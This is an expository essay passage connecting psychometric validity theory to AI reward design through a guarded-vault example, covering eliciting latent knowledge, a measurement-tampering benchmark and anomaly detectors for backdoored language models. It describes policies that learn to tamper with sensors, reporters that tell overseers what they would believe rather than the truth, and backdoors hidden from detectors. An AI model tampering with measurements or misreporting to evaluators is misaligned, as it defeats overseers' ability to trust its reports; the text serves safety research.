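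Agreement between two tests is weak evidence if they work in the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore asked for *convergent* evidence, meaning that different methods of measuring one attribute agree, and for *discriminant* evidence, meaning that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. Collecting both takes at least two attributes and two methods. One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of drives in rats. It used an obstruction box, in which the animal has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants, and an activity wheel. Part of their table of correlations looks like this, with reliabilities in brackets and the convergent values in bold:

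| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | not reported | | |
| Hunger, wheel | **0.48** | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | **0.33** | 0.87 | (0.92) |

A convergent value, the correlation between measures of the same attribute by different methods, should be well above zero. It should also exceed the correlations between measures that share only a method or share neither attribute nor method. The attributes should relate to each other in the same pattern throughout the table. Hunger's convergent value of 0.48 exceeds the correlations of 0.31 and 0.35 between hunger in one apparatus and thirst in the other. But hunger and thirst correlate at 0.54 in the box and 0.87 in the wheel, so a rat's score depends more on the apparatus than on which drive the experimenter meant to measure. In the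 wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlate with each other about as strongly as each does with itself on a repeat test. Campbell and Fiske call this effect of the method *method variance*, and found a great deal of it in the studies they reviewed.

If a photograph blocks the camera's view of the vault, what the camera shows is entirely a product of the measurement method. A table comparing measurements could reveal this if it included a different kind of measurement taken at the same time, although sensors that share a weakness can agree and all be wrong.

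### Correlation and cause

Evidence of this kind goes out of date when somebody alters the camera. Suppose the agent guards the vault for 1,000 nights, and each morning the owners open the door, note whether the diamond is there and replace it if it has gone. With the same probabilities as before, the camera correctly shows a diamond on 760 mornings and correctly shows none on 180. It misses a diamond on 40 mornings and shows one that isn't there on 20. The correlation between image and diamond is 0.82, far higher than the rats' 0.48.

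Once the photograph is up, the camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there, but the correlation in the file is still 0.82. Even if the owners add records from ten mornings with the photograph up, four with a diamond in place and six without, the correlation falls only to 0.80. Anyone who relies on the file will therefore still approve the camera.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the outcomes. The definition does not mention correlation. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) gives an earlier and longer version of the argument. Measuring the loudness of thunder is not measuring the intensity of lightning, even if the two correlate perfectly because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance.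 A measurement can also be valid without correlating with the attribute. If all the rods in a batch are equally long, a meter stick's readings have no correlation with length, but they are still valid measurements of it.

If somebody puts the diamond in the vault and takes it out while leaving everything else alone, the probability of an image of a diamond changes by 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 when the camera is clear, and by 1 − 1 = 0 when the photograph is up. On the causal account, the camera was a valid measure of the diamond's presence but no longer is, regardless of old records.

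The causal account states what must stay true for the camera's measurement to be valid, namely that light from the diamond reaches the sensor. It doesn't make a failure easier to detect, because nobody can observe a causal relation directly in a camera's output. Borsboom separates validity, which is a property of a test, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether the test has it. For validation, Borsboom and colleagues tell researchers to study the process by which an attribute affects the score, instead of the attribute's relations with other attributes. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching how people arrive at their answers and retesting them after an intervention. A careful investigator in the vault might therefore do much the same under either theory, although the two disagree about what validity is.

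The causal condition is also fairly easy to meet. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree", but Borsboom denies this and treats how well a test measures as a separate, technical question. Suppose the photograph is slightly transparent, so that the camera shows a diamond 100% of the time when there is one and 99% of the time when there isn't. The diamond still raises the probability that the camera shows one by 0.01, so the camera is valid but measures very badly. A trained policy would earn an average of about 0.859 for using this photograph and 0.80 for guarding, so it would learn to tamper. For a reward, the size of the difference matters at least as much as whether there is one.

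The estimate from history fails Borsboom's causal test, so it is a forecast of the diamond's presence, not a measurement of it. If a thief takes the diamond an hour after the camera dies, the estimate doesn't change. Guarding the diamond raises both the estimate and the chance that the diamond is still there, so the two can be correlated even though neither causes the other.

A reward based on a forecast can still be a good one, as it was when the agent guarded in the dark. But the forecast depends on the log, so it can't distinguish good guarding from bad. A policy trained by trial and error would earn the same reward for anything the log records as guarding, including standing in the right place and doing nothing. People can therefore rely on an objective without a causally valid sensor only if they have another reason to trust the model's assumptions about the effects of the agent's actions.

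### Valid inferences from invalid instruments

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score and what they do because of it. Borsboom responds with an invented test whose only item is "write down a number between 70 and 130". The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" is strongly supported, so it would be valid on Messick's view even though the test is worthless. Borsboom concludes that validity should be a property of the test.

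Both ideas are needed to explain the vault example. When a photograph blocks the camera, a correct model treats the camera's image as uninformative, as Borsboom treats those numbers. The camera has failed as an instrument, but the model's inference from its image is sound. An observation-based objective needs a valid camera, while a state-based objective needs a valid inference, which sometimes means recognizing that the camera provides no useful information.

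According to Messick, inferences can go wrong in two main ways. *Construct underrepresentation* means that an assessment leaves out part of the attribute. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the attribute affects the scores. This can make a test too hard, as when poor readers do badly on a history exam because its questions are long. It can also make a test too easy, as when a musician taking a sight-reading exam gets a piece they have already practised and scores too high.

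A camera that sees only the shape of a stone underrepresents the construct, because it can't tell a diamond from a glass copy. So does the estimate from history, which leaves out everything since the camera died. The photograph is a case of irrelevant easiness. Under either policy alone, the image may look like an ordinary reading, but the camera ranks the two policies in the reverse order of the diamond's safety. (Psychometricians would say that the measure lacks invariance across the two policies.)

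Coaching pupils for tests has long raised a milder form of this problem. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's thinking in school as well as the test score, the higher score is evidence for the test's validity. If it improves only test-taking, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. Training a policy to guard better resembles the first kind of coaching, and training it to use photographs resembles the second.

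Gulliksen's standard is stricter than the causal account. On the causal account, the clear camera is valid until somebody covers it. By Gulliksen's standard, the possibility that a photograph could raise the score without helping the diamond already counts against the camera's validity, even if nobody has tried it. Gulliksen's standard seems better for a reward, because a policy in training will keep trying different actions.

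### An argument with four links

Testers can collect almost any kind of evidence and call it validation. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) compares them to a pilot who has lost his radio and compass but reports that he is making excellent time. Kane proposes writing down the *interpretive argument*, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision. The *validity argument* gives the reasons to believe that chain. Testers should first gather evidence on the assumptions that look most doubtful.

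Kane was writing about examinations. A similar argument for a state-based objective would have four links, beginning with the causal relation that produces the observation.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| State to observation | The image depends on the diamond as the measurement model assumes, whatever the agent has done | Move the diamond in and out after each kind of action the agent can take, and inspect the lens |
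| Observation to belief | The model draws the right conclusion from the image, and draws none when the image is uninformative | Compare beliefs with what people find behind the door, using clear, covered and dead cameras |
| Belief to reward | The readout responds to the diamond and not to its image, and uncertainty does not earn too much | Score cases in which the diamond and the image come apart, and look for thresholds such as alarms |
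| Reward to the decision to train | A policy that earns more keeps the diamond safer, including the policy that training eventually produces | Open the door after training, at times the policy cannot predict |

The photograph breaks the link from state to observation, but a correct model accounts for this at the link from observation to belief, so the objective still works. When the camera is dead, the image contributes nothing to the inference, so evidence of validity should address the model's assumptions about theft and about what guarding achieves. The alarm objective fails at the link from belief to reward, because it favours the photograph even when the model is correct.

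The decision to train on an objective needs its own evidence because it involves a judgment about consequences. Kane lists the relative value of the possible outcomes among the assumptions behind such a decision. An objective that is right 99% of the time may be good enough to rank two finished policies, yet unsafe to train on if the remaining 1% includes scoring a photograph as the real scene.

Under Kane's rule about doubtful assumptions, the owners should first test what happens when the lens is covered. Footage from guarded nights is easy to collect, but another thousand nights of it would teach them nothing about covered lenses. Suppose they put the photograph up themselves and open the door on ten such mornings. The faulty model predicts that they will find a diamond on an average of between eight and nine of them, but they will find one on about four. If the model were right, the probability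 of finding four or fewer would be less than 1 in 1,000, so ten inspections would be enough to expose the error. But the owners can run this test only if they have thought of the photograph, because Kane's method can rank only the assumptions that somebody has noticed.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes that losses of validity multiply across the stages of an evaluation, so the whole evaluation can be less valid than its weakest stage. If three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and the vault example shows two reasons for caution. A good model can make up for a bad camera, so a loss at one stage may not persist. Training can also push a policy to exploit the weakest stage, in which case an estimate averaged over ordinary cases is too optimistic.

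### What "the true state" refers to

A critic might say that a diamond needs none of this machinery, because it is either in the vault or it isn't, whereas psychometrics deals with things like intelligence that nobody can look at. The critic is right that Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist, a serious hurdle for an intelligence test, is no obstacle for the camera. When the owners open the door, they can also ignore networks and compare the camera's output with what they see.

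But people can open the door only on some nights, and the reward must also cover the others. The comparison supports the objective only if the inspected nights resemble the rest, and they may not if the agent can tell when an inspection is coming.

The inspection may also be no better than the instrument it is meant to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a dot-counting test for "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. When questioned, the psychiatrist says that one patient seemed easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which helped tip the rating toward "rigid". Counting dots may be just as good a sample of rigidity as straightening a blotter. The same problem arises when an inspector glances at a glass copy and reports a diamond, although there is at least a fact about whether the object is a diamond.

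For some objectives, there may be no fact to observe apart from the indicators. A diamond's presence causes its indicator, the image, but in an index of socioeconomic status that adds up salary, education and neighbourhood quality, the indicators determine the status. Psychometricians call this a *formative* model. Borsboom regards it as "indexing" rather than measurement and treats the choice of indicators as a matter of convention and usefulness. Validity still applies to the components, so one can ask whether a question about income measures income.

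Some indices of wellbeing are defined as an average of other scores. Suppose an AI system manages a city, and its reward is the average of the residents' scores for income, health and housing. The "true state" of this index is the average of the true scores. If the system falsifies income records, it is tampering in the same sense as an agent that tapes a photograph in front of its camera. If it raises income by 6 points and lets health fall by 3 while housing stays the same, the index rises by 1 point. The sensors are working, and the model's belief about the index may be accurate. Residents who think the city has become worse are objecting to how the index is defined, which better inference can't fix.

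One can tell the two kinds of construct apart by asking whether changing an indicator directly also changes the construct. Changing the image leaves the vault as it was, but changing people's incomes changes the index. Wellbeing can be either kind. A person's satisfaction with life may cause their answers on a questionnaire, in which case a false answer misrepresents that satisfaction, much as an altered image misrepresents the vault.

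### Benchmarks as psychological tests

AI developers test systems with *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When a system does well on a benchmark of mathematics problems, people usually credit it with mathematical ability, which is a construct. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for designing evaluations around constructs, but warned against simply giving AI systems tests written for people. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire has little effect on people's answers but can substantially change a language model's. Fast responses are often a sign of intelligence in people, but in an AI model they may just mean that the model is small.

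In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or had none, and slightly under half came with no rationale or evidence for their validity. Branford and Kraft also describe a proposal by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that researchers turn a loose background concept into a precise definition for a stated purpose before they build the instrument. Otherwise, an engineer and a cognitive scientist may both say "mathematical ability" but want different tests.

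A measurement can be invalid without any tampering. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven of them. For example, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Invalid scores may be too low or too high, so findings like these do not show that AI systems are less capable than people think.

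Latent-variable models try to estimate the ability that produced a set of scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared three such models on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Factor analysis, the usual method for human abilities, yielded a dominant factor that appeared to be little more than the size of each language model. This is a failure of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar failure from 1936, in which parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with each other no better than with parts of a test of mental alertness.

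The second approach in Kearns's comparison was an extension of *scaling laws*, which predict performance from a model's size. It ignored measurement error, and its estimates fitted the particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns's own model gives size and error separate places:

$$\text{size} \to \text{capability} \to \text{benchmark score}$$

Size influences capability, and capability influences the score, with some measurement error. The new model described the data more simply than factor analysis did and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

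Like u(b), these estimates infer a hidden quantity from observations, but they describe differences across a population of systems. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model for differences between people does not establish a cause within any one person. By the same reasoning, a factor that separates strong language models from weak ones need not correspond to anything inside a particular language model.

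Kearns suggests that combining many flawed benchmarks should improve the estimate, by the law of large numbers. That holds when the flaws are independent, but not if a developer trains a system on questions from many benchmarks. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and that only a verbal agreement ruled out training on it. If questions do get into the training data, all the affected scores rise together. A latent-variable model that doesn't account for this will infer greater ability, just as the faulty vault model infers a diamond from a photograph.

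## Finding the intended state inside a learned model

In a latent-variable model of benchmark scores, a researcher decides in advance which variable represents ability. The vault calculations also used a variable labelled in advance, since the belief had an entry called "diamond present" and the reward was the probability assigned to that entry. A neural network's internal numbers, called *activations*, have no such labels, and training the network to predict camera footage doesn't show which of them represent the diamond.

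### Prediction does not label the variables

Suppose a very small model has learned that the vault has two hidden states. In state A the camera shows a diamond 95% of the time, and in state B 10% of the time. These figures fit two labels for state A equally well, "diamond present" and "something that looks like a diamond is in front of the lens", though a designer would probably choose the first. On guarded nights the two labels are either both true or both false. They differ only when somebody covers the lens with a photograph, which never happens in the training footage. If the designer used Hibbard's method, the specification "a diamond inside the vault" would match state A, whether or not state A still tracks the diamond when a photograph covers the lens.

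A larger model trained on more varied footage might represent the photograph separately, but training it to predict creates little pressure to do so, even though the owners care most about the nights when the photograph is up. Suppose that happens on one night in 10,000. On that night, the faulty model gives an image of a diamond a probability of 0.44, while a model that includes the photograph gives it 1. Including the photograph therefore reduces prediction error by log₂(1/0.44), or about 1.2 bits, on that night, but by only about 0.0001 bits per night on average. Once a model includes the photograph, keeping track of the diamond behind it reduces the error no further unless the photograph later comes down.

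The argument applies to any agent whose utility function takes a learned model as its input. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent can't model it exactly and has to use approximations. It selects approximations that predict its sensor inputs well, but they may not preserve the features its utility function depends on. The photograph is a case in which models with similar predictions give different utilities, so a designer can't simply assume that similar predictions lead to similar utilities.

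Large language models are a more hopeful case because they learn from text about almost everything. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that such models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that some directions in their activation space track whether a statement is true. The information a designer wants may therefore already be in the model, but the designer still has to distinguish it from other information that agrees with it in every case people can check.

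### Different scores for the same indicators

Psychologists have a related problem with factor analysis, the method that Kearns tried on language-model benchmarks. In the simplest version, each indicator is a multiple of one hidden factor plus its own random error:

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + \epsilon_i$$

Enough data will determine the multipliers, but not each person's value of f. To see why, split f into the best linear estimate that the indicators allow and a remainder, e, that is uncorrelated with all of them. Then reverse the sign of the remainder:

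$$f = \hat f + e \qquad\qquad f^{*} = \hat f - e$$

The two versions have the same variance and the same correlation with every indicator, so no correlation in the data favours one over the other. If the indicators account for a share ρ² of the variance of f, the correlation between the two versions is

$$\rho^2 - (1 - \rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

With three indicators that each correlate at 0.5 with the factor, ρ² is 0.5, and the lowest possible correlation between two sets of factor scores that fit the indicators equally well is zero. With twenty such indicators, it rises to 0.74.

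The comparison with neural networks is an inference and holds only in part. In both, the data constrain how a hidden quantity relates to the indicators but do not determine its value in a particular case. The psychologist has too little information about each person, and more tests of the same factor reduce that shortage. A network that predicts footage may already have all the necessary information about the diamond, but the designer faces many functions of its activations that give the right answer on guarded nights, however many such nights there are.

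### What a human concept refers to

A variable in the machine's model has to match the designer's concept, which is itself part of the designer's model of the world. In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people value latent variables, things they can only infer. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants more than smiling faces, and may care about people they will never meet. Happiness, trees and diamonds are latent variables in a person's model of the world, but some latent variables refer to nothing real. For example, if someone values the happiness of ghosts and ghosts don't exist, a machine can't make the ghosts happier.

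The *pointers problem* is the problem of working out which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. Wentworth assumes that the person reasons ideally and maximizes expected utility, to show that the problem doesn't depend on human irrationality. An AI system that adopts the person's model also adopts its errors, so it may predict badly. If the system uses a better model of its own, that model may contain nothing that the person's utility function can take as input.

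An AI system could try to avoid the problem by asking people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. In the essay's example, some of these worlds include a genocide in a country that gets little attention. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the system learns to prefer worlds where the graves stay out of the news. It has optimized people's estimates of how good a world is, much as the photograph makes the owners believe they still have a diamond.

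The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. People would then have to predict the consequences, and they would have to understand the actions. Nobody in the Middle Ages would have understood genetic engineering, for example. The system could also observe how people behave, but their behaviour depends on their estimates, and it can't show how much they value things that their choices don't affect.

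Wentworth is more optimistic about concepts such as "tree". Trees resemble each other, so we can learn about the rest by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model of the world would find the concept useful. The same is probably true of diamonds, so the difficulty in the vault is mostly picking out the right variable. For an objective such as wellbeing, it may also be unclear whether there is a single right variable.

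Even a correct match may not last, because a learning agent revises its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the states and objects in an agent's model its *ontology*. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* if it replaces its ontology and its utility function has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms.

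De Blanc's solution is to translate. Let φ give, for each new state s, a probability for each old state s₀ that it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then the average

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s_0} \varphi(s_0 \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

To find φ, an algorithm searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. It translates a state, predicts the effect of an action in the other model, translates the result back and compares it with the original model's prediction. It also compares the two models' predictions about the sensors. The algorithm uses only the structure of the states, not their names.

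In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old interior positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four old positions, the same translation would have given a utility of 1 to the fourth new position and about 0.5 to the middle one. This seems a sensible compromise, though no fact about the corridor makes it correct.

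The method could go wrong when applied to the vault. Suppose the old ontology has the states "present" and "gone", and the new one adds "gone, with a photograph over the lens". In the new state, the camera always shows a diamond, so the old state with the closest sensor predictions is "present". A translation based on sensors alone would therefore give an empty vault with a photograph over the lens nearly the same utility as one that holds the diamond. Comparing the effects of actions might correct the mistake, for example if the agent can take the photograph down and find the vault empty.

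De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. An agent could avoid ontological crises if its utility depended only on observations, since the set of possible observations never changes. But that design makes a delusion box attractive to the agent.

### Two reporters with the same answers

In its 2021 report on the vault, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report turns this into a training problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. One network, the *predictor*, predicts the footage that would follow from a sequence of actions. A second, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, and they want it to keep answering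 correctly in cases they can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A *direct translator* finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* predicts the footage and gives the answer a person watching it would give.

| Case | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
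| Diamond present, lens clear | diamond | "yes" | "yes" | yes |
| Diamond gone, lens clear | no diamond | "no" | "no" | yes |
| Diamond gone, photograph up | diamond | "no" | "yes" | no |

If every lens was clear and the cameras made no ordinary errors, both reporters would answer all 1,000 training questions correctly. Now suppose that ten of the cases involve an empty vault and a photograph that nobody noticed. People would label these cases "yes", so the human simulator would still match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator would match only 990. Training would then favour the human simulator.

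Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They call an answer *honest* if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model, and they replace the human simulator with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluation process would judge to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator. The second result holds because honest and simulated answers receive the same reward on all the training data, so a training method that selects only by performance on that data could produce either kind of agent.

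This theorem makes the generous assumption that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it applies even when there is no pointers problem to solve. However, it covers only training methods that do not distinguish between equally capable agents. It does not cover methods that favour certain kinds of internal computation, such as direct translation.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 to design such a method, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The judges tested each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable predictor for which the proposed training would still favour a human simulator.

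Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A direct translator can give different answers about two worlds that produce identical footage, while a human simulator can't. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers and describing a randomly chosen world that fits the footage.

Another proposal penalized sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In one example, a series of thieves each steal the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of it. The first screen takes a second to go up, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth goes up between two frames of the camera. A direct translator reports every theft, but a human simulator reports the first nine and then says that the diamond is safe, even though the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. "Almost the same" is hard to define for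 the predictor's activations. For example, if a predictor stored its model as sentences, adding the word "not" would change the activations only slightly, but they would then describe a very different world.

Other contestants limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. They expected a human simulator to need the predicted footage and a direct translator to need the earlier calculations that produced it. But in some cases, determining what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining what is true, and the limit then favours the human simulator.

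These counterexamples are hypothetical networks, so they show that a proposal could fail, not that it usually would. The Alignment Research Center considered one proposal that compresses the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The center expected that, in practice, the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a more recent proposal, varies the quality of the evaluator and tells a language model during training how reliable the oversight behind each example is. Once the model is in use, people ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. In the vault example, some training labels might come from people who had seen one camera and others from people who had opened the door. This gives the model examples of how answers change as evaluators improve, which ordinary training does not.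 But the model could learn to treat "ideal evaluator" as the best evaluator in its training data, which would fit the examples equally well.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

Experiments can partly settle whether real networks behave like direct translators or human simulators. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, was an early attempt to find out. It contains four text datasets, in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the measurements are supposed to reveal.

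The simplest set uses a vault written in Python, which is a list containing a diamond object. Two pieces of code, a "protector" and a "robber", can change the list or anything around it. Three measurements then check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the functions for shine and printing so that they always give the results a diamond would. The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and all three measurements are still positive.

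| Dataset | Measurements | True answer | AUROC for predicting a measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | shine, hardness and printed contents | whether the diamond is still in the vault | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | what an auditor would find in three checks on a company's money | whether the AI in the story reached its profit target | 0.92 |
| Text properties | whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | whether the original text met a condition that adds all three | 0.84 |
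| Function correctness | whether a program passes each of its tests | whether the program is correct | 0.77 |

The last column gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. For the stories, both the measurements and the true answers came from GPT-4, a much larger model, rather than from real events.

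Each dataset has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements always match the true answer, and a larger *untrusted* part, in which some don't. Roger and colleagues call an example with all-positive measurements a *real positive* if the true answer is also positive and a *fake positive* if it is negative. A detection method can use the text, the measurements and the knowledge of which examples are trusted, but not the true answers in the untrusted part. Its score is again an AUROC, here the probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one. A model that only predicts measurements could score badly, since all the measurements are positive in both cases.

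Most of the methods begin with a network that has learned to predict the measurements and then train a *probe*, a simple readout of the network's activations. They differ in the examples they use to train the probe.

- Training on the trusted part alone teaches the probe to tell positive cases from negative ones there, in the hope that it will learn the true answer. This has the same weakness as training a reporter, because the true answer and the measurements always agree on trusted examples.
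- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other. The probe learns to distinguish these from trusted examples, in the hope that successful tampering resembles tampering that partly failed.
- *Dirtiness probing* compares trusted positives with untrusted ones. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, so the method works only if the fakes look more unusual.
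- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction in the activations that best separates all-positive measurements from the rest. A probe that the researchers then train on trusted examples can't rely on that direction and may find the true answer instead.

A fifth method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, retrains the whole network. The network predicts each measurement individually and also predicts whether all of them will be positive. Exclusion fine-tuning continues to train the individual predictions but stops training the overall prediction on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive. If the network calculates the true answer and signs of tampering separately, the overall prediction may then depend only on the true answer.

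On the diamond data, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A score of 0.93 means that a fake positive outranks a real one in 7% of pairs. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers also trained a probe on the true answers. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the other methods came to that estimate, so their scores are a better guide. They are high enough to be useful for filtering data. The researchers also used the two probes to set thresholds meant to let through 5% of the fakes, without looking at the true answers. These thresholds let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

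The methods did worse on the other datasets. On the stories, the three methods that add something to ordinary probing beat the simple baselines but stayed far below the nearly perfect probe trained on true answers. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. The trusted stories were short and simple, and the feature the probes learned from them correlated with the wrong answer in the harder stories. For text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering was again the best method but fell short of the ceiling. For function correctness, no method beat the simple baselines, although the network was also poor at predicting the tests.

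One variation shows how a probe can find the wrong variable even when it appears to work. Roger and colleagues added a section to each story that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe that had been the best then failed, even though the added section should have made the task easier. They concluded that the probe may learn "would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "is there any tampering?". The two questions have the same answer in the training examples, where the tampering left contradictions, but opposite answers when tampering succeeds completely. Training a whole new network to recognize evidence of tampering worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers attribute the difference to the first network having learned to predict the measurements, which made it focus on what the auditor would find.

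The theory behind a successful method can also be wrong. Exclusion fine-tuning was supposed to work because it kept training the individual measurements while leaving out part of the overall prediction. But when the researchers dropped the individual measurements, the score on the diamond data stayed about the same, at 0.90.

The benchmark tests detectors on fixed examples written by people or GPT-4. No policy learned to tamper or to avoid the detectors, so a score of 0.93 reflects how accurately a detector judges ordinary fakes, not how it would perform as part of a reward, where a policy could search for the fakes that score best.

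### Looking for unusual processing

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, another idea from ARC, compares how the predictor arrives at its predictions, so nobody has to find the diamond inside the model. It starts from trusted cases, in which the predictor's output is an image of a diamond for the ordinary reason that a diamond is in front of the camera. When the predictor makes the same prediction in a new case, the detector checks whether it came from the same kind of processing and raises an alarm if it didn't, without having to identify what is wrong. This avoids the pointers problem for the diamond, but someone must decide which differences in processing matter. A clever new way of guarding the vault may also involve unusual processing, so a detector that flagged every difference would penalize the policy for finding better methods.

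In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on language models with a deliberate fault. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned normal processing from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to distinguish the two groups on hard questions with new names.

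The best method had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral but only 0.79 for Llama, and it needed the unlabelled test questions in advance. For Llama, the averages on all topics except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and topic. The researchers also ran one detector, for Mistral, on an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob. It did at least as well there as on the new version for every topic but one, and much better for many, probably because it could recognize the names. As with the stories, a high score did not show that a detector had found the intended difference.

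Most such detectors look for unusual patterns in the activations, and a model can learn to hide those. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at activations. They make many small random changes to a trained network's parameters and record how much each change harms its performance on trusted examples. They also record how much each change affects the network's confidence in its own answer to a new input. If the answer depends on the same machinery as the trusted examples, the two should rise and fall together. In symbols, the basic score for a new input x is the average correlation

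$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big]$$

where w stands for the altered parameters, each z is a trusted example, ℓ is the network's error and ŷ is the answer that the unaltered network gave. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Their main tests use *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and sets off with a trigger. In image classifiers, the method's best version for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence, on a scale where a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The lead was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59, when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data. One language model replied with an insult if the user's biography showed they were a software engineer, and otherwise answered normally. The method detected this backdoor with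 an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the method scored 1.00 and the best of the four scored 0.91.

Keenan and colleagues also report smaller experiments on deliberately misleading images, images of an unfamiliar kind and the quirky language models. None of these tests measurement tampering, which matters because of why they think the method works. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it tends to rely on parameters that ordinary answers hardly use, and random changes to the parameters affect backdoored and ordinary answers separately. A predictor that correctly predicts a photograph will fool a camera has no such constraint. It may compute what the camera will record in the same way whether the diamond is real or printed on paper. If so, its errors in the two cases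 will rise and fall together, and the photograph will look normal to the method.

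## Whether several sensors can expose tampering

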